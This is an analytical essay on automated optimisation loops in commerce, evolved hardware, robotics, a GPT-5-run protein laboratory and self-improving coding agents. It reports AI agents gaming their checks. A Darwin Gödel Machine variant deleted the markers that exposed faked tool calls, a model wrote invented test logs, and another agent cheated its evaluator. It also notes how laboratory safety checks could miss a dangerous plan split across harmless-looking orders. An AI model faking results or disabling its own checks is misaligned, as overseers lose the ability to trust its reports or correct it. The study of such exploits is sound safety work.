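Suppose α is 0.2 and β is zero. An offline gain of 18.2% should then raise sales by about 3.6%. If sales instead fall by 3.6%, the prediction was too high by about 7.2 points, so the channel lowers β by a fifth of that, or 1.4 points, and adjusts α slightly. Removing a lasting bias this way takes about 15 rounds, or more than two days. A language model therefore reads the results of the last 20 rounds and can move β by up to 10 points at once if it finds a consistent error.

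In the first country, Sortify started with what it had learned from earlier runs and ran seven rounds in 25 hours. The live results for rounds 2 to 7, compared with a control group, were as follows.

| Round | Sales value | Orders | Ad revenue | Advertiser value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.6% | 0.0% | +0.7% | +7.9% |
| 3 | −1.5% | +1.7% | −0.8% | −1.0% |
| 4 | +0.2% | +1.7% | −8.7% | −8.1% |
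| 5 | +1.9% | +3.8% | −5.8% | −5.6% |
| 6 | +0.9% | +2.7% | −9.4% | −10.8% |
| 7 | +9.2% | +12.5% | +5.7% | −8.9% |

The offline score rose from +18.2% to +41.6% while sales value went from −3.6% to +9.2%. The last round, which produced the +9.2%, is much less impressive than it looks. Cheng and colleagues warn that it covered an early-morning window with only about 12,000 impressions. If those impressions were split equally between two groups and 5% of them led to an order, a high rate for a shop, each group would have about 300 orders. Chance alone would then typically move the difference in orders by about 8%. The best gain in sales value before that round was 1.9%.

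The evidence from the second country is much more convincing because the final test lasted seven days rather than 3.5 hours. Sortify started there without any history, and in its first 11 rounds sales value averaged 2.4% below the control group's. People then narrowed the range of settings it could search. In 12 more rounds, only one setting raised both sales value and ad revenue, by 2.6% and 6.1%. People froze that setting and tested it for seven days. Sales value per user rose by 4.15% and ad revenue by 3.58%, and Shopee then put the setting into full production. Because people had chosen the setting and kept it fixed, the test doesn't show that customers or the company would have done well if the loop had kept running.

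Sortify also didn't settle. In the first country, the weight on orders from advertisements swung between 1.96 and 8.91 over two full cycles, although the second swing was narrower. Cheng and colleagues attribute the swings to a real conflict between showing advertisements and showing the products that customers would otherwise buy. A setting that favours one hurts the other, and the next round overcorrects.

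### The price of breaking a limit

Shopee's staff set Sortify's goal and its limits, for example that the influence share of orders may fall by at most 5%. The loop then adjusts how heavily it penalizes violations of those limits. This is the preference channel. Each candidate's offline score is

score = 10 × (relative gain in sales-value share) − sum over *j* of λⱼ*v*ⱼ²

where *v*ⱼ is how far the candidate goes past limit *j*, and λⱼ is the current penalty for doing so.

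The penalty weight λ matters as much as the limit. At λ = 20,000, exceeding a limit by one percentage point subtracts 20,000 × 0.01² = 2 points, which cancels the reward for a 20% gain. At 1,000, the lowest value Sortify allows, the same violation cancels only a 1% gain, so breaking the limit will often raise the total score. At 80,000, the highest value, it cancels an 80% gain.

Sortify raises the penalty by 28% after a round that violates a limit and lowers it by 8% after a round that respects it, so it takes about three rounds within the limit to undo one increase. This rule is cautious, but the language model can also halve or double a penalty in each round if it cites past rounds as evidence. Under the routine rule alone, a penalty would need 38 rounds within the limit, or just over six days, to fall from 20,000 to its minimum. If the model also halved the penalty every time, it would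 reach the minimum in four rounds, with the written limit unchanged at 5%.

Nothing in the published results suggests that this happened. They do show a related problem, that a measurement can get worse if no limit protects it. Advertiser value, a measure of what advertisers get for their money, was negative in every round from the third onwards. It isn't among the limits that Cheng and colleagues list, and they acknowledge that optimizing for sales and orders can systematically reduce it. CORAL's budget is a stronger limit because the optimizer enforces it exactly and the language model can't change its price.

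### How one trial spoils the next

Carry-over can lead a loop to prefer the wrong setting. Suppose a shop normally makes 100 sales a week. In week 1 it tries candidate A, a countdown timer that persuades ten customers to buy now instead of the following week. The shop makes 110 sales. In week 2 it tries candidate B, a clearer product page that really adds three sales a week. But ten of that week's customers have already bought, so the shop makes

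100 + 3 − 10 = 93 sales

A before-and-after comparison shows a gain of 10 for A and a loss of 7 for B, but A's true effect is zero and B's is a gain of 3. Repeating the experiment won't correct this, because if the shop keeps alternating between the two, it will sell 110 under A and 93 under B every time. Each repetition will add more evidence for the wrong candidate to the archive.

Parallel groups can do better, depending on how the shop forms them. Suppose that in week 1 only half the customers see A, so A brings forward five sales. In week 2, half see B and the other half see the original page. Each half would normally account for 50 sales.

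| Comparison in week 2 | Sales with B | Sales without B | Apparent gain per 100 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after, A shown to everyone in week 1 | 93 | 100 | −7 |
| New random groups | 49 | 47.5 | +3 |
| B shown to the customers who saw A | 46.5 | 50 | −7 |
| B shown to the customers who didn't see A | 51.5 | 45 | +13 |

New random groups spread the missing sales evenly, so these cancel out when the groups are compared. Reusing the old groups is no better than comparing before and after, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

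Even a well-randomized one-week test overstates A's benefit. During the week A runs, its half makes 55 sales and the other half makes 50. But A also reduces sales the following week, which only a longer trial would reveal. If the same customers kept seeing A for a second week, their sales would fall back to 50, the same as everyone else's.

CORAL is exposed to both problems. It holds each setting for a full cycle and compares the periods before and after the change. It also uses an A/B result where one is available. Sortify always has a control group, but a purchase made the next day falls outside the 3.5-hour window. If the same customers stay in the test group, that purchase counts towards a later setting.

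### Carry-over in real experiments

Carry-over is a well-known problem in statistics. Cochran formally discussed it in 1939, according to *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025). *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) calls it "ubiquitous" in online experiments, although the standard tests assume it doesn't exist.

At Microsoft, an experiment's effects on users sometimes lasted weeks or months after it ended. Kohavi (2012) describes a common experimental setup that sorts users into fixed groups, called buckets, and reuses them from one experiment to the next, which can carry these effects into later experiments. One experiment moved several metrics unrelated to the change being tested, and many of these effects disappeared in a larger rerun. In another case, engineers checked the buckets for a week before a 47-day experiment and kept monitoring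 them after it ended. The difference in how often people visited took about three weeks to fade. After an experiment with a serious bug, the buckets still hadn't fully recovered three months later.

The remedy was to randomly reassign users for every experiment, as in the second row of the table. Airbnb's experience suggests that this works. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) describes random assignment based on both the user and the experiment, and reports no evidence of carry-over between back-to-back experiments. This is evidence against the idea that continuous testing must bias its own results. Earlier tests may still have affected users, but good randomization removes the bias by spreading those effects across both groups.

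Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Experimentation*, build the same remedy into a design for experiments that never end. New candidates can join at any time, a control group is always present, and every change to the list of candidates triggers a new random assignment. The design also limits false winners, which would otherwise pile up as AI systems generate more candidates. Each candidate has an evidence score that starts at 1 and tends to grow if the candidate works. If it doesn't work, the chance that its score ever reaches 2,000 is at most 1 in 2,000, however often someone checks. Later candidates generally need a higher score to be confirmed as winners, but each confirmed winner lowers the score required of those that follow.

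In a simulation built from 18 months of headline tests by the website Upworthy, this method kept the share of false winners below its 5% target. Without the correction, the share was about ten times higher. The main version assumes that each person takes part only once, which avoids personal carry-over but doesn't measure it. A shop with regular customers can't easily make that assumption. Sandoval and colleagues treat repeated participation separately.

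Parallel groups don't work for some systems. If a ride-hailing company changes prices for half its passengers, both halves still compete for the same drivers. Such companies often run switchback experiments, which turn a change on and off for the whole system, but this brings back the before-and-after problem. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) studies systems in which the effects of a change fade at a steady rate. It shows that the error of a standard design shrinks with the cube root of the experiment's length, while it could shrink with the square root if effects didn't carry over from one period to the next. Halving the error therefore takes an experiment eight times as long, instead of four.

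Ignoring the data from just after each switch recovers most of the loss. In the shop example, if each candidate runs for two weeks and only the second week counts, A scores 100 and B scores 103, which ranks them correctly. It is hard to know how much data to ignore. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) shows that the best schedule depends on how long the effects last, and offers a way to estimate that duration from data.

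Some effects last far longer than one cycle of a fast loop. Advertising typically influences sales for six to nine months, according to research cited in *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (2019). In six months, CORAL would complete about 60 cycles and Sortify more than 1,000.

### When the loop moves its own target

A loop that tracks seasons and fashions is chasing a target that moves by itself. Carry-over means that the loop also moves the target, and the usual definition of regret then stops making sense. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a replacement called policy regret. It compares the loop's results with what would have happened if it had used one setting from the start:

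policy regret = (total reward if every setting had been *s*\*) − (total reward of the settings actually used)

where *s*\* is the single setting with the highest total.

In the countdown timer example, if the shop uses A every week, it makes 110 sales in the first week and 100 in each later week, because using A each week brings forward ten sales from the next. Switching to B in any later week would have produced only 93 sales that week. Judged one week at a time, A is always the right choice and the shop has no regret. But using B all year would have produced 5,356 sales instead of 5,210, so the policy regret is 146.

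A loop can therefore make the best available choice in every round and still be stuck with the worse setting. To escape, it has to accept one bad week. Arora and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee policy regret that is small relative to the number of rounds if the environment can react to everything the loop has done. If the environment's memory is limited, a method with good ordinary regret can be adapted by grouping rounds into blocks longer than that memory, as *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) explains. This slows learning, which is a drawback for a loop whose main advantage is speed.

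### The comparison with a thermostat

All this can reasonably be described as ordinary automatic control. A thermostat adjusts a running system without anyone's approval, and nobody considers it an agent. CORAL and Sortify also take a measurement and make a limited correction. Sortify's routine updates to α and β use a standard signal-processing method. Control engineers are also used to carry-over, such as a radiator warming a room after the heating switches off. Sortify's swings resemble those of a controller that overreacts to delayed information.

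The reply is mostly right about these two systems. CORAL can only move settings within fixed ranges or choose from a fixed menu. Sortify's language model can change only β and the penalties, and ordinary code cuts off any value outside the permitted range. If it returns nothing usable, Sortify skips the model's corrections for that round. These restrictions probably do more to keep the systems safe than the language models do.

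The comparison is weaker in other respects. A thermostat stops heating when the room reaches its target temperature, but these loops keep trying to increase sales or engagement, however high they already are. Engineers can also predict how a thermostat will behave because they understand how rooms warm up, but they have no equally reliable model of millions of customers.

The language model and its memory let the loop act on its history, whereas a simple thermostat responds only to the current temperature. If the history shows that the last change went too far, CORAL's model can partly reverse it. If a saving was harmless for some users, the model can extend it to others. Sortify's model can detect an error that has lasted five rounds and correct it in one step, where the routine method would need ten or more rounds. Cheng and colleagues describe this as "learning how the system learns".

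A thermostat on its own fails Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different consequences. If a larger budget for some video source began to drive viewers away, CORAL would probably detect the drop and cut that budget within a few cycles. This kind of adaptation doesn't require a language model, since Sortify's α could also turn negative after enough bad rounds. A language model makes adaptation faster and lets it draw on more kinds of information, but nobody can calculate in advance how the model will respond to a particular history.

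A loop would need a memory of past rounds to exploit carry-over deliberately. In the shop example, the archive would show that the week after A is always bad. A language model might infer that A only moves sales forward from the following week, and drop it, which would be a clear improvement on a simple before-and-after rule. The same ability could let it favour settings that make customers easier to sell to in later rounds. Neither company has reported this. The memories are also short. CORAL's model is given nine days of results, and Sortify's 20 rounds cover little more than three days.

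Neither company has published a comparison with the same loop running without a language model, so it is hard to say how much the models help. Sortify's model made five corrections in round 2 and two by round 7. This could mean that the predictions had improved, but seven rounds of very noisy data aren't enough to establish that.

Meta's next steps for CORAL would weaken the thermostat comparison further. Meta wants to reduce human supervision and suggests extending the loop from budgets to the logic that retrieves and ranks videos. An engineer can check a list of permitted budget changes before the loop starts, but would have no such list if the loop could rewrite the ranking logic.

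## Physical experiments as the fitness test

A physical test can depend on its surroundings in ways that nobody has listed. A search scored by physical experiments may therefore be harder to contain than it looks, even though tests on chips and chemical mixtures mostly avoid the problems of testing on customers, who talk to one another and remember earlier trials. Engineers discovered these unlisted dependencies in the 1990s, when they began to evolve electronic circuits. They distinguish extrinsic evolution, which scores each circuit in a simulator, from intrinsic evolution, which sets up each circuit on a real device and measures what it does.

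### Thompson's tone detector

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the best-known intrinsic experiment. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A designer would normally use a clock or a timing component, but Thompson allowed neither and limited the search to a 10 × 10 corner of the chip. Many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds.

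A string of 1,800 bits set the function and connections of the 100 cells. The search began with 50 random strings. In each generation, it kept the best string and produced 49 new ones by crossover and random mutation. To score a string, a PC loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. Apart from two calibration factors, the score was

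fitness ∝ |average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz|

Without the calibration factors, circuits that just copied the input to the output received a small score, and the search got stuck on them. The run lasted two to three weeks, most of it spent on the five-second tests. By about generation 4,100, after roughly 200,000 tests, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages.

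Thompson then froze cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did, and some of those had no wired path to the output. Freezing one of them severely disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell received the value it computed. The cells with no such path probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

A simulator of the chip's logic would not have reproduced this, because in such a simulator a cell can affect others only through its wires. Designing the circuit on paper would take equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon, which Thompson considers impractical. The equations would also have to be specific to one part of one chip. When Thompson moved the final population to another region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, and the search needed 100 more generations to restore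 perfect performance. The circuit worked across the 10°C range of temperatures that occurred during the search, but a 60-watt bulb beside the chip or a cool breeze through the laboratory windows caused errors.

### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an experiment on an "evolvable motherboard" that Layzell had built, a grid of electronic switches that can connect components in any arrangement. The search had to make a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors, without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give the search somewhere to start.

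Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from PCs elsewhere in the laboratory, and these signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds each measurement lasted. Copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch supplied the very high input resistance that a radio needs. In a software search, this would count as an evaluator exploit. The circuits used the loophole that Layzell had opened to get the search started.

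Other circuits depended on the laboratory in different ways. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to ground through it. Others stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after a restart, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the switches were set in the same order as before. Leftover electrical charge may explain this, which would make it a small case of carry-over inside the device.

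Bird and Layzell argue that simulating the evolution of a new sensor is practically impossible, because a programmer has to specify in advance which influences can reach the circuit, and nobody would think to include the PC on the next desk. People can still use a simulator to confirm an influence they already know about. When the researchers added a resistor to represent the oscilloscope, the simulated circuit worked. However, one of the true oscillators failed in simulation even after they included all the stray capacitance they expected.

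The evolved radio had one predecessor. In 1958, Gordon Pask passed current through a metal-salt solution in which iron threads grew and dissolved. He increased the current whenever the device behaved as he wanted. In about half a day, it grew a structure that could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Bird and Layzell call both devices "epistemically autonomous" because the experimenters hadn't decided which kinds of information the devices could use.

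### What a surprising result is evidence of

This is a limited kind of autonomy. The search that produced the radio had only a list of bit strings and their scores. It changed the strings at random and had no model of radio waves or PCs. A circuit that happened to pick up a steady signal scored higher, so the search copied it. A search over physical devices will use whatever the apparatus connects to without planning or intending anything, so a surprising effect is not enough to show agency.

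Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the search together with its laboratory might still be an agent, because it would probably have found something else in a room without PCs. But Google's closed search for a scheduling rule meets the same condition, so the radio doesn't strengthen the case for agency. The radio is evidence about how many ways a candidate can affect its score. Evidence of planning would have to come from the proposer, such as notes in which a language model predicted the radio signal before the trial.

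The radio circuits received signals from the PCs but did not affect the PCs. Such outside influences can distort the score even when an evaluator is closed, and the resulting circuit may fail elsewhere. A trial that affects its surroundings carries a different risk, because it can harm people or equipment while it runs.

Engineers can test for a suspected influence by removing it and scoring the candidate again, as happened by accident when someone unplugged the soldering iron. Thompson also planned to score each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on one chip's quirks would score badly. This works well for influences that engineers think to vary, but nobody would have varied the radio signals before knowing that they mattered.

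### The gap between simulated and real robots

Most evolutionary searches in robotics score robots in a simulator, and the winners may not work in reality. Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) explain in *Embodied Evolution* that evolved controllers can exploit features of the simulator that don't exist in the physical world. Scoring on real robots avoids this but takes far longer. In an example they discuss, testing 100 generations of 100 controllers would take one robot about five years, while 100 robots working in parallel could finish in 18 days.

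Watson and colleagues ran the search within a population of eight robots. The robots tested control programs while doing their task and exchanged parts of those programs, and the better performers had more offspring. No central computer chose the parents, and no one had to approve a winner before it spread. The evolved controllers beat a hand-designed one on a simple task. Power and wear were constant problems, and the researchers built an electrified floor so that the robots wouldn't have to stop and recharge.

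The gap between simulation and reality can still be large. In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), coding agents designed small robots from toy-brick parts, motors and a custom 3D-printed piece. Each robot had to cross an obstacle such as a wall, a rope or a seesaw. Fifteen designs passed in a simulator based on public data about the parts. The researchers built all 15 by hand, but none crossed its real obstacle in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears slid out of mesh. In the simulator, one kind of pin could resist 24.5 newton-millimetres of twisting force, but the real pin resisted only 4.5.

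One of the agents, Claude Opus 5.5, then improved the simulator by requesting bench measurements and comparing simulated runs with videos of real ones. After that, 66% of the new designs that passed in simulation also crossed the real course. At the two easier difficulty levels, 73% did, and this rose to 93% after the agents watched videos of the failures and redesigned the robots. A robot passed if it succeeded in any of up to three tries, so these percentages overstate how reliably the robots work.

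During the redesign stage, an agent could edit its own copy of the simulator that scored it, which would normally let it cheat. Nehme and colleagues limited the size of each edit and accepted an edit only if the robot that had failed on video then failed in simulation too. The redesigned robot still had to cross the real obstacle, so the agent couldn't succeed just by making the simulator more lenient.

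The experiment also shows that language models can make physical scoring more practical, because they can succeed in so few attempts that it is feasible to build some of the designs. At the easiest level, the agents passed 98% of tasks within the simulation budget. A genetic algorithm and random search passed none with the same budget, and at most 20% with ten times as much. The agents' existing knowledge of engineering probably explains most of this advantage, since the strongest agent passed with its first idea in more than half of its runs.

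### Language models scored on real robots

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) scored candidates on real robots throughout the search. It used up to eight stations, each with a two-armed robot and its own coding agent. The agents first wrote software, with guidance from people, to keep the robot within safe limits, reset the scene after each attempt and judge success from cameras and sensors. This software then stayed fixed while the agents rewrote the robots' control programs and training code without human intervention, copying successful changes from one another. This resembles embodied evolution, with language models in place of random mutation.

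All three agents tested could push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two failed on real robots. Friction and the block's movement varied between trials and between machines. The headline result is a 99% success rate on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie. That measure allows eight retries, so a robot that failed more than half its individual attempts could still reach 99%. Resetting the scene removes one source of carry-over between trials, but it can't undo wear on the robot.

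A physical score needs as much protection from cheating as a software one. *RHO* (2026) evolves robot control code, and its developers isolated the evaluator after the coding agent cheated in early attempts. *SEAR* (2026) grades the final program using information that the agent can't see. The evidence for *SEAR* comes mostly from simulation, with 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones.

To keep such evidence apart, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, propose a ladder with five levels.

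| Level | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| E0 | The artifact runs |
| E1 | An ideal solver can complete the task |
| E2 | The task separates better policies from worse ones |
| E3 | Training on it improves a new model |
| E4 | The resulting system works on a real robot or under a documented change of conditions |

The ladder's top level combines two kinds of evidence. Wang, Xu and colleagues mention "expensive physical evaluations" in *When Search Becomes Memory* (2026), but they scored every robot body in a simulator. Lessons from designing small simulated robots helped their system design larger ones, which might count as a documented change of conditions even though nobody built a robot. The ladder also doesn't record whether real results guided the search, as a live-scored loop requires, or only tested the winning candidate.

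| Work | Source of scores during the search | Did real results guide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Simulator | No |
| Gao and colleagues, cloth-folding tool | Simulator | No |
| Nehme and colleagues | Simulator, then real builds | Yes, through corrections and redesigns |
| Xiao and colleagues | Real robots | Yes, throughout |
| Gao and colleagues, block-tossing tool | Real robot and an operator's judgement | Yes, throughout |

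The evidence for the two tools from Gao and colleagues differs widely. In simulation, two rounds of revision raised the success rate for folding cloth from 0% to 80%, but this was measured from only five starting positions. On the real robot, a coding agent revised a program for tossing blocks into a bowl, using joint measurements and an operator's opinion of each throw. The operator rejected a high lob, and the team also withdrew a version that was too fast for the robot's motors to follow. In the final test, 78% of the blocks landed in the bowl, but all six landed in only one of three trials. The robot succeeded in all three trials of each of five other tasks. These results are encouraging, but a robot that succeeds only half the time would still pass three trials in a row 12.5% of the time.

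### GPT-5's protein recipes

In the largest of these physical searches, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. Each mixture tested contained DNA for the protein, cell extract and many other chemicals. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds and cut the cost of the protein by 40%.

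This is a live-scored loop, because the results of real experiments determined what GPT-5 proposed next. But it searched over recipes rather than programs, and GPT-5 wrote code only to analyse data and prepare designs. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab*, the technical report by Smith, Wong and colleagues, attributes 480 of the plates and 29,527 of the mixtures to GPT-5's designs. Each plate tested 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. The results available to the model were not the only difference between rounds.

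| Round | Plates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 started without examples or results |
| 1 | 32 | It received the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | People began adding chemicals it had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | It gained internet access, a computer, more data and a paper describing the best earlier recipe; people also improved the DNA and cell extract |
| 4 | 62 | The approach stayed similar |
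| 5 | 128 | People introduced a rubric for grading its reasoning |

Performance jumped in round 3, but at least five things changed in that round, so the results can't show how much of the jump came from GPT-5's search, the published recipe or better cell extract.

Before a plate could run, software checked its layout, controls, number of copies, chemicals and volumes. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the laboratory needed because some failed these checks. Only two flawed plates got through, an impressive rate of less than 1%. On one, GPT-5 had overridden a required volume of buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells ended up with too much liquid. The team added a rule to prevent this. On the other, a unit-conversion error left only glucose and ribose in each well, and no protein formed. The checks covered whether a design was valid and whether the equipment could run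 it, but the published list of constraints includes no check for whether a mixture would be dangerous.

People still did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the procedures for the robots, made the DNA and cell extract, prepared the chemicals, loaded the machines and monitored the laboratory remotely. When GPT-5's notes showed that identical mixtures were giving very different results, people changed the chemical stocks to make the measurements more consistent. They also tested the best recipes by hand in small tubes.

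### How good is the 40% figure?

The comparison depends on two quantities:

cost per gram = cost per litre of mixture ÷ grams of protein per litre

The best earlier recipe cost $1,676 per litre and produced 2.4 grams per litre, so each gram cost $698. GPT-5's cheapest recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram, which implies about $1,283 per litre. The cheaper mixture and the higher yield therefore contributed about equally to the lower cost per gram.

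Most of the saving on the mixture came from using less cell extract and DNA. The other chemicals in the earlier recipe cost only about $144 per litre, so even eliminating that cost would account for little more than a third of the $393 saved. The laboratory's standard procedure normally fixed the amounts of extract and DNA, so GPT-5 may deserve little credit for reducing them, but it did have to find a mixture that still produced plenty of protein with less of both.

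Smith and colleagues took the earlier recipe's performance from the published paper and report no test of it in their own laboratory. Differences in DNA, cell extract or handling could therefore account for part of the gain. They did use the same prices for ingredients that both recipes shared. The possibility that the winning recipe scored well by chance is a smaller concern, because all six finalists they list cost between $422 and $470 per gram when retested in tubes.

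Yields on the plates also predicted yields in the tubes only imperfectly. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in a tube but only 0.29 on a plate, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. Another finalist made 0.78 on a plate but 2.77 in a tube. Smith and colleagues also tried one recipe on twelve other proteins. Nine were detectable, and six were plentiful enough to see with a standard laboratory test. The system clearly found good recipes for one protein, but it is less certain how much better they are than the old recipe and how widely they work.

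### What limits a physical loop, and what loosens it

Physical trials are slow. A protein mixture usually sat for 20 hours before it could be measured, and RoboBuilder's 135 robots took an estimated 240 hours to build, repair and test. Running trials in parallel saves less time than adding machines would if the speedup were proportional. When Xiao and colleagues went from one robot to eight, the time needed for the block-pushing task fell only from about five hours to two, partly because the agents spent more time reading one another's work. Trials also use up materials and wear out equipment. For trials on real robots, Guo and colleagues expect these costs to be far higher than the cost of calling a language model. In Ginkgo's laboratory, chemicals and disposable supplies cost more than staff.

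The strongest limit is a fixed menu of actions. GPT-5 could choose amounts of listed chemicals but couldn't invent new operations for the laboratory robots. Smith and colleagues deliberately kept it from writing the robots' procedures. Thompson's search also had a safe menu, because no setting of the cells could damage the chip, but cells without a wired path to the output still affected the result. Limiting a loop's actions to a fixed menu therefore doesn't determine which parts of the world can affect its score.

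General-purpose equipment allows more kinds of action. A robot arm with a gripper and a program that a language model can rewrite can do much more than a machine that only dispenses liquids into a plate. RoboBuilder's agents could also design a new part for 3D printing, although people had to build the robots. If an automated assembly line built them instead, people would lose a chance to notice a bad design.

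Buying new chemicals loosens the limits further. GPT-5 suggested so many that the researchers asked it to rank them. People then bought the ones that were for sale, which excluded most of the enzymes, and added them to the menu. If the software could place orders, it could expand the menu without anyone reviewing the change. DNA would be the most important item to control, because it determines which protein the mixture makes. In this experiment people supplied the DNA, so no recipe could redirect the search from cheap fluorescent protein to a different product.

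Remote laboratories let software anywhere run physical trials. Ginkgo's laboratory receives a design as a data file and sends back measurements. Separating the laboratory from the proposer could improve safety, since the laboratory can refuse a design even if the proposer recommends it. It could also hide the purpose of an experiment, because the laboratory may see one harmless-looking plate at a time while the plan connecting the plates exists only in the proposer's notes. Checking each design separately would miss a danger that comes from the sequence.

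The safety measures in these projects are mostly practical limits on equipment. Xiao and colleagues end an attempt immediately if a robot leaves its safe range. Gao and colleagues say that deployment also requires tests for unsafe movements, destructive commands, leaked secrets and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in the model's input redirect it. OpenAI acknowledges that a model able to improve laboratory procedures may affect biosecurity, and says it assesses and reduces such risks through its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. Its announcement gives no assessment results for this laboratory. The safety case would be stronger with a test of whether the laboratory's own checks reject a dangerous design, including one split across several orders that each look harmless.

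## Candidates and proposers that act on their own

A software agent is harder to predict than a protein recipe, because a chemist can see everything the recipe will do before mixing it. Engineers use "agent" to mean a program that prompts a language model for an action, carries it out, checks the result and prompts the model again. In a search loop, either the candidate or the proposer can be an agent. A candidate agent chooses its own actions throughout every scoring run. A proposer agent can also act between scoring runs, for example by running experiments to decide what to try next.

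### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known search over agents is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody can prove this for most changes to real software, so the *Darwin Gödel Machine* tests each change instead.

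Their search evolves the code of a coding agent, including its tools, its prompts and its way of working. The language model behind the agent stays the same. The first agent can only run shell commands and view or overwrite files. Each round then has four steps:

1. The search picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few children have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
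2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's earlier tests and suggests one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it does well enough, 50 more. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is poor.

The same agent is therefore a candidate when it takes the tests and part of the proposer when it writes its child. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that as an agent gets better at coding tasks, it will also get better at rewriting itself, since rewriting itself is a coding task too.

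After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents could replace one passage of a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and they made several attempts at a task and chose the best. When the researchers had the original agent write every child, the gains tapered off early, which suggests that self-improvement contributed to the results. The new code also helped a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which went from 19.0% to 59.5% on SWE-bench.

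### A variant that defeated its check

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's account of research it took part in, reports that the language model sometimes faked tool use when its input grew very long. It wrote a command and an invented result as ordinary text, such as a log of six passing tests that it had never run. The false log then became part of the agent's input, and the agent later took it as proof that its code worked.

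Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the search itself to look for a remedy for faked tool calls. The agent's code added special markers to the record whenever it actually used a tool. A model faking a tool call tended to copy the markers into its own text, so a marker there showed that the call was fake. Each variant received a score from 0 to 2 based on three coding tasks.

In 150 rounds, one variant legitimately reached 1.67. It came from a line of agents that had learned to detect and remove invented results. Another variant scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers, although its instructions said to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent results, but without the markers the check could not detect them.

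Ordinary program search also produces evaluator exploits, but here the candidate contained part of the system that measured it. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent, which seems to have helped, because such exploits were more frequent when the agent could see those functions. But the check still relied on records produced by the agent's code. A live metric can have the same weakness. For example, if a customer-service agent marks its own cases as resolved, a variant can raise its score by changing which cases it marks.

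This exploit was easy to catch because the archive stores every change, so a reader could see the deleted lines. The published account shows that such exploits happen but does not report how often.

### Later self-improving agents

Later systems improved two parts of this loop: the choice of parent and the evidence that the parent uses to rewrite itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) judges a parent by its whole family. Let *S* be the number of tests that an agent and all its descendants have passed, and *F* the number they have failed. The search uses Thompson sampling, the same method that Qiu and Miikkulainen used to divide web traffic. It draws a random number for each agent, with an average of

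(1 + *S*) / (2 + *S* + *F*)

and expands the agent with the highest draw. Suppose agent A passed 2 of its 10 tests but its descendants passed 30 of 40, while agent B passed 6 of 10 and its descendants only 10 of 40. A's draws average 33/52, or 63%, and B's average 17/52, or 33%. The search will usually choose A, although B is the better coder.

This makes sense in a sandbox, where an ancestor can help its descendants only by passing on good code. In a live-scored loop, the family's score could also reward an agent for leaving customers or computer systems in a state that helps its descendants.

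*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps this way of choosing parents and gives the agent more evidence for each edit. Earlier systems showed the agent the record of one failed task. This system can also show it its own attempts at two different tasks, or an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch of the family tree.

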